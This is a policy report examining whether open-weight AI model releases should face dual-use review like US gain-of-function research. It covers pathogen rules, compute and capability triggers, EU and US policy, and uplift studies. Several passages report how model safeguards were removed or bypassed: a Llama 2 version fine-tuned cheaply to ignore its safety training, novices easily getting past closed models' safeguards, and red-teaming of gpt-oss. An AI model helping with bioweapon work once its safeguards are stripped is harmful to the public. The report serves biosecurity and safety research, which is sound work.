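# Should open-weight AI releases get dual-use research oversight like gain-of-function work?

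## How dual-use research is reviewed, and who wants model weights reviewed the same way

An open-weight artificial intelligence (AI) model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquires during training. Anyone can download the weights, then run and modify the model without asking the developer. Google, Meta and Mistral have published weights, while other companies keep theirs on their own servers and sell access. Some biosecurity and AI governance researchers fear that a future open-weight model will help someone make a biological weapon, and they want a check on the most capable models before developers publish the weights. The precedent is the review that risky pathogen research in the United States must pass before the government funds it.

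Dual-use review covers two overlapping kinds of research. Dual-use research of concern is life-science research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent, such as a virus or a bacterium, new or stronger properties. Much gain-of-function research raises no concern, and oversight targets the work that makes an agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread.

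### How the pathogen rules grew

The present rules go back to a dispute over two papers. By 2011, two research teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 killed an estimated 60% or so of the people who caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), though nobody had confirmed that it spread from person to person. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed its position in March 2012, after the teams had revised their manuscripts, and both journals published the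 papers that year. Meanwhile, H5N1 researchers voluntarily paused their experiments until early 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

This case is the closest parallel in this history to the argument over model weights, because the danger lay in information that nobody could take back once it was released. Yet the rules that followed mostly apply much earlier, when a scientist asks for funding.

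In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In 2017, a review framework replaced the pause. It required funding agencies to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. Separate policies from 2012 and 2014 governed dual-use research of concern. In May 2024, the Biden administration merged the framework and these policies into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

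One day before that date, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The replacement took more than 14 months. The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", and NIH suspended projects that seemed to fit the description.

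The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, is the governing document as of December 2026. Parts of the review system are still being set up. The new federal review body was due in mid-October and the agencies' guidance in mid-November, while research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension stays in place until agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. In July, NIH told scientists in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would remain on hold until it had settled its own requirements.

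### The 2026 procedure, step by step

The 2026 policy bars federal funding for the riskiest experiments, which earlier policies put through extra review. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a change in the species an agent can infect, and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Reviewers still assess "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that experts would expect to produce one of these outcomes with a non-trivial likelihood. They must make sure that the project will not become dangerous gain-of-function research.

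Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the investigator's institution then certifies that the application is truthful.

If the project might qualify, it goes to the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members with enough life-science expertise to judge such work and no conflicts of interest. The committee and the investigator write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application is submitted. If the funding agency is interested, they must then write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on physical access to the laboratory and early disclosure to journals.

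The agency passes these papers to a single independent review body that serves the whole government. Its members are to come from fields including microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The body's target is to send the agency a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or where national security requires it. The agency then makes the funding decision. The body may also audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year, which is the main protection against researchers who wrongly clear themselves.

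Review continues after funding is awarded. The institution's committee checks the mitigation plan at least once a year. An investigator whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, and a researcher's violation may count as the institution's own. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which could expose them to suits under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

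Nearly all of this oversight depends on federal funding. An institution that takes federal life-science money must also screen its privately funded projects and report the risky ones, while one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do so. The White House acknowledged this gap in the policy's first footnote, where it called for further statutory action to stop such research at all US entities. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that the private sector does a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The main exception is the statutory Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register if they hold any of the dangerous agents on its list, regardless of who funds the work.

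A company that trains an AI model with investors' money has no federal grant to lose. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

### How well the older rules worked

There is little evidence that pathogen oversight works, though anyone who wants to copy it assumes that it does. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that NIH referred four projects to the HHS panel under the 2017 framework between 2018 and July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth was not funded. For most of that period, NIH supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents listed in the dual-use policies.

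Four referrals could mean that very little research is dangerous, as defenders of the existing rules have argued, or that the filter let most research through. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) lends some support to the second reading. HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated," so each agency could interpret the phrase for itself, and the department had no assurance that it was seeing every proposal it should. That year, the government's biosecurity advisers also found that the definitions of pandemic pathogens were too narrow and that the dual-use framework applied to only a small fraction of life-science research, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*.

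One coronavirus project shows how much depended on those definitions. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology used NIH money to insert spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. They found that the result could infect human cells. Some critics say the 2014 pause should have covered this work. Others answer that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

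Research institutions, on the other side, complain that the overlapping policies are a burden and could drive work to countries with looser rules. When the 2026 policy appeared, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the forbidden categories so broadly that ending the research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that 40 projects were suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

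Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, has long wanted stricter controls, while Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, has leaned towards protecting research. They usually disagree, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found both fairly content with the 2024 policy. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, though he disliked how little the public would learn about individual reviews, and Gronvall thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Both dislike the 2026 version. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks officials could make it anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

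Nobody has measured the results of these reviews. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no outbreak definitively traced to gain-of-function research of concern, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that COVID-19 came from such research. The experts split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. So it is impossible to say how much harm the reviews prevented or how much good science they held back. From a sample of four, the reviews do show that reviewers can get risky experiments changed before they start.

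### From pathogens to model weights

The idea of withholding an AI model for safety reasons became widely known in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published only a version with 124 million parameters. It held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long-running debates about responsible publication.

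OpenAI then began a staged release, giving access in steps, with checks between them, before any full release. It released a 355-million-parameter model in May 2019 and a 774-million-parameter model in August. Between releases, it watched for misuse and let outside universities study the risks. It released the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own replica in August.

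People still disagree about what GPT-2's quiet outcome shows. It fits equally well with the view that caution gained useful time and with the view of the many researchers who thought from the start that the danger was exaggerated. Unlike in pathogen review, OpenAI set the conditions, judged the evidence and made the decision itself, and no outside body could have refused the release or penalised the company for going ahead.

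Five years later, in March 2024, biosecurity specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the government to intervene. Their *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* is a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that was then preparing a report on open weights. The comment covers large language models and also biological design tools, the specialised AI models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological sequences.

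The Center based its case on the speed of progress and on how easily outsiders can alter a published model, not on a claim that the models of the day were dangerous. It accepted that small studies had found no statistically significant advantage for people planning an attack with a language model over people using a search engine, and that having a plan does not give someone the skill to carry it out. The developers of Evo, an open biological design tool, had kept viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants) out of its training data as a precaution. Less than a month after the release, someone had further trained Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not a pandemic threat, but the episode illustrated the Center's point that, once the weights are public, outsiders can reverse a developer's decision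 to leave an ability out.

From this the Center drew some fairly modest requests:

- The government should develop tests of whether a model makes it easier to recreate pandemic-capable viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new variants that could start a pandemic.
- It should consider mandatory limits on open access where the risks exceed the benefits, while vaccine developers and others with good reason could still use the models.
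- It should prepare narrow export controls, which might allow the Department of Commerce to stop a developer from posting dangerous weights online, but it should not impose them yet.

The proposal relies on export controls and includes no institutional committee, developer attestation or funding condition. Export controls make sense because much of the money is private, and they bind private companies as well as grant holders. They also carry legal risks, and the Center acknowledged that earlier attempts to control the spread of software were a cautionary tale.

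Others who share the worry also stop short of proposing pathogen-style review. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has favoured making developers legally liable for catastrophic misuse of weights they release. A detailed proposal to send each release through an institutional committee and then a national board is hard to find. The nearest working example may be a Stanford University scheme that Bernstein and colleagues described in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Applicants to a university AI funding programme had to convince a faculty panel that they had thought through their project's risks to society before they could receive the grant. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. This scheme also enforces review through funding, but it covers research plans at one university rather than finished models, and a company has no reason to apply.

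So "oversight like gain-of-function work" could mean testing before release, limits on access or liability after the fact. These are different policies, and a person could sensibly support one and reject the others. Defenders of open weights, of whom Meta and its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun were for years the most prominent, can raise three main objections to any of them.

The first is reversibility. A laboratory can halt an experiment that goes wrong, and much of the 2026 procedure depends on this, from the yearly checks to the 24-hour notice. Nobody can recall model weights once others have downloaded them. Supporters of review see this as a reason to check before release, but it also means reviewers get only one chance.

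The second problem is that if one developer holds a model back, another may publish an equally capable one from a country where the reviewers have no authority. Johns Hopkins itself raised this problem in its comment, and asked the government to consider whether comparable models would be available from sources it does not control.

The last objection concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues, cited on this point in the Johns Hopkins comment, want the debate to focus on that added risk rather than on everything a model can do. If a release adds almost no risk, reviewing it delays useful work without preventing any attacks.

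## Deciding which open-weight releases fall under review

Developers publish far more open-weight models than any committee could examine, and most are small, specialised or well behind the best. Review therefore needs a trigger, a rule for deciding which releases must go through it. In pathogen policy, the trigger is the type of research. Most AI law so far has used training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, while the newest US scheme uses measured capability, or what the finished model can do. Scientists can describe the type of research before they apply for funding, and developers can work out the compute before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists.

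### The type of research

Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, the seven outcomes that can make research with a biological agent dangerous gain-of-function work are:

1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
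5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

None of these describes a general-purpose AI model. The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, a toxin, other infectious material or a component of these, and training a language model doesn't alter any microbe. The developer also isn't seeking any of the seven outcomes. Because the definition requires research with a biological agent, models fall outside it even though the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research and lists an "information hazard" among the possible harms.

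The policy also addresses in silico research, which scientists do entirely by computer. If a project plans to create or modify a dangerous agent designed by computer, the policy applies as it would to any other laboratory project. Purely computational work remains free of review, including building new models and using them to design novel agents, as long as no "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country of concern, is involved. On a plain reading, a federally funded team could train a model on viral genomes, design a virus with it and publish the weights, and would need a review only when it proposed to build the virus.

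The 2024 policy also kept purely computational work out of its mandatory review, but encouraged institutions to oversee such work when it could yield models that directly enable the design of a pandemic pathogen or a novel agent. The 2026 policy doesn't include that encouragement, though it directs the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology meets AI. The 2026 policy is therefore stricter than its predecessor on laboratory work but, if anything, looser on models.

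There is a reasonable case for applying oversight only when someone tries to make a design in a laboratory, because a design cannot infect anyone until it is made. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that many AI-generated designs may not work at all. A federal policy of 5 November 2026 adds another control at this stage by requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on model developers. But this defence works only if someone catches the dangerous order, and the purchasing rule does not cover buyers without federal funding.

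Officials could rewrite the list to cover any model that gives substantial help towards one of the seven outcomes. The new list would usefully describe what to worry about, but it would no longer be a rule about types of research, because a developer could apply it only by testing the model.

### Training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because biology models need far less compute. The reports had to cover how developers secured the weights and the results of their safety tests, but developers did not need permission to release a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations.

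Training compute is attractive as a trigger because a developer can calculate it in advance and an official can check the calculation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter, to identify models that warrant notification and closer testing. The test results would help decide which safeguards to use. The paper also advises regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes.

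Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Even so, Biden's general threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of a leading company's releases in 2026. The EU's threshold of 10^25 may or may not have caught them, since a model under 10^26 can still be well above 10^25.

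Efficiency gains will also let models with the same abilities fall below the lower threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after, which is below the EU threshold. Open-weight releases have already shown this effect. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which outperformed it on most of the tests DeepSeek published and took roughly a tenth as many operations.

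A fixed threshold also catches more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded from its own projections that regulators must either handle the growing number of models or keep raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. About 15 models a year would meet it. However, a moving threshold would suit open weights poorly, because an open model that trails the frontier could drop out of review when a competitor trained something bigger, even though the open model had become no safer.

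OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss should reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The measure would therefore miss much of what a reviewer needs to know.

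### What the EU requires of open models

The AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

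The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities and number of users. This limit on the exemption is sound because publishing a model can replace some of the paperwork that explains it but does not reduce the harm the model could do.

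A developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble says early notice is particularly important for planned open releases, because compliance is harder to secure after release.

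Some of these duties suit downloadable weights better than others. Developers can still test a model and assess its risks before publication. Incident reporting is harder because they cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Protection against theft serves no purpose once the weights are public, so the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, ends those security measures at that point.

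The rules also cover modified models poorly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. But fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would remove only the official download, not the copies people already have. The Act requires no approval before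 release, so a developer can publish once it has done its own assessment.

### How US policy came to exempt open models

In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had received the Johns Hopkins comment, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. It recommended that officials collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the risks justified it. Collecting evidence would include standard tests and audits, which the government might compel "if appropriate".

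However, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026), removing the main legal means of getting the information that monitoring needs. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*) favoured open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, though it also called for national-security assessments of AI.

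Testing before release returned in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order providing for classified benchmarks (see AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*) and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models. Officials previewed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. It covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who used it.

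In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the same account of the exemption from three people familiar with the policy, and note that open models did not yet match the best American ones. That gap is the best argument for the exemption. If open models trail closed ones, the government will usually see a dangerous ability in a closed model first and have some months to prepare. There is also an economic argument. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August, the signatories wrote that American leadership in AI depends on a strong, open ecosystem and not on one frontier model.

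For anyone worried about irreversible releases, though, the exemption is backwards. The government tests closed models, which a company can restrict or switch off if they turn out to be dangerous.

Officials seemed to have doubts from the start. At the same August meeting, they told companies they were considering adding open models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a *WIRED* report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

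It is not publicly known whether it did so. The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and the August reports appear to be the latest public information about open models. More than 25 organisations had asked the White House to publish the framework by 10 September, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed the text to write its own rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. As of December 2026, US developers of open weights therefore have no published rule to follow, and the last reported position is that they are exempt.

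The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also covers some of these developers. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's xAI), Meta and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, and the last two have both published weights. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor capabilities and risks, including biological ones. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee then check the controls. The article mentions no separate treatment of open weights. If Meta trained a frontier model and meant to publish it, the promised controls should therefore apply during training, but Meta could not monitor other people's copies once the weights were out.

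The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord gives no outside body the power to stop a release. It also does not bind companies that did not sign it, including Mistral and every Chinese developer.

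### Measured capability

A capability trigger would put a model under review if it can do something dangerous, however its developer trained it. For biology, the tests might measure whether a model can correct a failed laboratory procedure or help someone re-create an extinct virus. The Johns Hopkins specialists requested this kind of test. A capability trigger comes closest to addressing what worries supporters of review, but it is also the hardest trigger to define.

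Officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" in the US framework, according to Fortune (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing US media, reported that the test would be a model's score on cybersecurity benchmarks and that companies and the White House might disagree about which scores qualify. If that is the test, a model with ordinary hacking skills but unusual expertise in virology might never be reviewed. Pathogen oversight had a similar problem with the term "reasonably anticipated".

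"State-of-the-art" is a bad standard for open weights, even if officials define it well, because it compares a model with its rivals. For example, a closed model might become able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and an open model might reach the same level a year later. The open model would escape review because it is behind the state of the art, even though it is the first model with that ability that anyone can download and alter. The trigger for reviewing open releases should therefore be a fixed level of ability. The assessment that follows should determine whether a release at that level adds much risk, given what is already available.

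Several bodies could do the measuring. The developer has the model and knows it best, but also wants to release it. Some companies already test for biological risk under their own policies, and in June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require such tests, with published results and accountability to a public agency. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads evaluations of early models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The center could do the same for open releases. The August framework divides the work among various officials rather than giving it to one office, which makes consistent decisions less likely.

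The tests must come before publication, because nobody can act on a bad result afterwards. They should also cover the model a determined user could make from the release by removing its safeguards and training it further. The framework reportedly favors testing models close to launch, which would suit open weights, provided the developer publishes the same version the testers saw.

If capability alone triggered review, developers would have to test every model to find out which ones need testing. A low compute threshold could instead select the releases that need a short standard test, with an even lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Only a worrying score on that test would lead to a full review. The designers would have to set the first threshold well below 10^26 operations and lower it as training becomes more efficient. That would bring in more small developers, so the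 short test would have to be cheap enough for a university group to run.

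## Assessing how much a release adds to the risk

Reviewers have to estimate a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to existing dangers. Researchers have a sensible method for doing this, but very little data to use with it.

### A six-step method

The method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from the way computer-security specialists analyse attacks. The two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and their co-authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

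1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the technical and legal defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

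Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. The complete one dealt with computer-generated child sexual abuse material. In their own preliminary analyses, they found that open models added little risk when attackers used them to find software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They also found that open models added considerable risk for fake intimate images, which people were already making with these models in vast numbers. For biological weapons, the research could not establish the marginal risk either way.

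That finding does not show that the risk was low, and the paper doesn't claim that it was. What to do in the meantime depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the US pathogen policy, the scientist must assess the danger before the work begins. Kapoor and colleagues would have governments fund research and consider further measures once it has shown a significant marginal risk. This order is reasonable for most technologies but harder to defend for open weights, because the proof may arrive after the release, when nobody can withdraw them.

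The method also does not determine whether a model should be released. It cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding the model, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. A review committee would need its own rules for both.

### The Llama 2 hackathon

The biosecurity study among the seven, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), came from Kevin Esvelt's group. The researchers asked 17 people, some with no background in biology and some who were graduate students in synthetic biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists. Participants had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a virus that caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus to which people today have considerable immunity, to keep the exercise low-risk.

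The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had recently released. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the version that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training nearly always tried to help. That fine-tuning cost about $200, whereas training the original cost several million dollars. The researchers also trained the altered version on virology papers, but this made no appreciable difference.

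No participant obtained everything needed, though one came very close. The models' invented facts and references wasted a lot of the participants' time. Gopal and colleagues accepted that 2023 models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but concluded that future models would. They also concluded that even perfect safeguards would then be useless, because anyone with the weights could remove them.

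They proposed liability and insurance as the remedy. Lawmakers would define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the economic damage. A developer would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe to which its weights contributed, regardless of who carried out the attack or whether the weights were published or stolen. Developers would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties. The precedent is nuclear power, where plant owners pay for accidents regardless of fault.

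Under this strict liability scheme, insurers would do much of a reviewer's work by charging more for models with dangerous abilities and less for models that outside evaluators had tested thoroughly. Kapoor and colleagues object to strict liability because open developers have little ability to monitor or prevent what others do with their models. But this lack of control is also the best argument for it, since developers can still decide whether to release a model. However, an insurer would have to estimate the marginal risk to set a premium, and would have no better data than a committee.

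The main criticism of the hackathon is that it had no comparison group using only a web search, so nobody can tell how much of the participants' progress came from the model. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the study had identified the threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but left out the other four steps. A colleague of the researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, made a similar point in a personal post, *Public Weights?* (2023). The colleague found the paper convincing evidence that people can strip the safeguards from public weights, but wrote that it would take a group with no model to show whether the models of the day already helped people towards a pandemic.

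One of the paper's authors replied to critics online and conceded most of this. The author wrote that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed having one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the results did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The author did not change position on future models, arguing that language models are valuable because they act as cheap experts, not merely because they repeat facts. Some sceptics answered that the real obstacle to making a weapon is practical laboratory work, and that explanations do not remove it.

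### Two studies with comparison groups

Researchers have since tested both positions by measuring uplift, which is how much using an AI model improves a person's ability to do a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received only laboratory safety training and some general tips on using AI.

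Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but these differences were not significant either. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

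The trial was less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

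Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely by computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The paper gives the increase as 4.16 times, but its range of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that experts had tried.

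One exception was a long virology problem, on which people with models scored 0.53 and people without them 0.58, a statistical tie. The result is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. The researchers had also given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the advantage models usually give in finding the right source. If they are right, some of the uplift measured on other tasks came from faster searching, and a determined attacker with more time could partly make up for the lack of a model.

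The two studies can both be right because Zhang's participants had to produce a correct answer, while Hong's had to make an experiment work by hand, where one bad step could spoil it. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show good technique. Novices also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. On one laboratory task, people with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

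A high score on a written biology test therefore gives a reviewer reason to look further, but it is a poor measure of danger by itself. A laboratory trial is better evidence but hard to fit into a review. The new federal body aims to review a pathogen project within 90 days, and an eight-week trial would take up more than half of that, even without the time needed to recruit volunteers and analyse results. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, when the companies already had newer models.

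Neither study measured what an open-weight release adds. Hong's participants used only closed models. Zhang and colleagues name only closed models, but their participants could also use others. Of these three experiments, only the hackathon was designed to test an open model, and it had no comparison group. An open model of equal ability would presumably help a novice about as much as a closed one, but this is an inference.

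In Zhang's study, about 90% of the participants with models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards. If closed models' safeguards barely slow anyone down, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds less risk than people tend to suppose. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed release is safe. Still, a company can strengthen a closed model's safeguards after release, but it cannot do that for copies of an open model on other people's machines.

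### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI has made the fullest public attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss language models in August 2025, OpenAI staff tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work.

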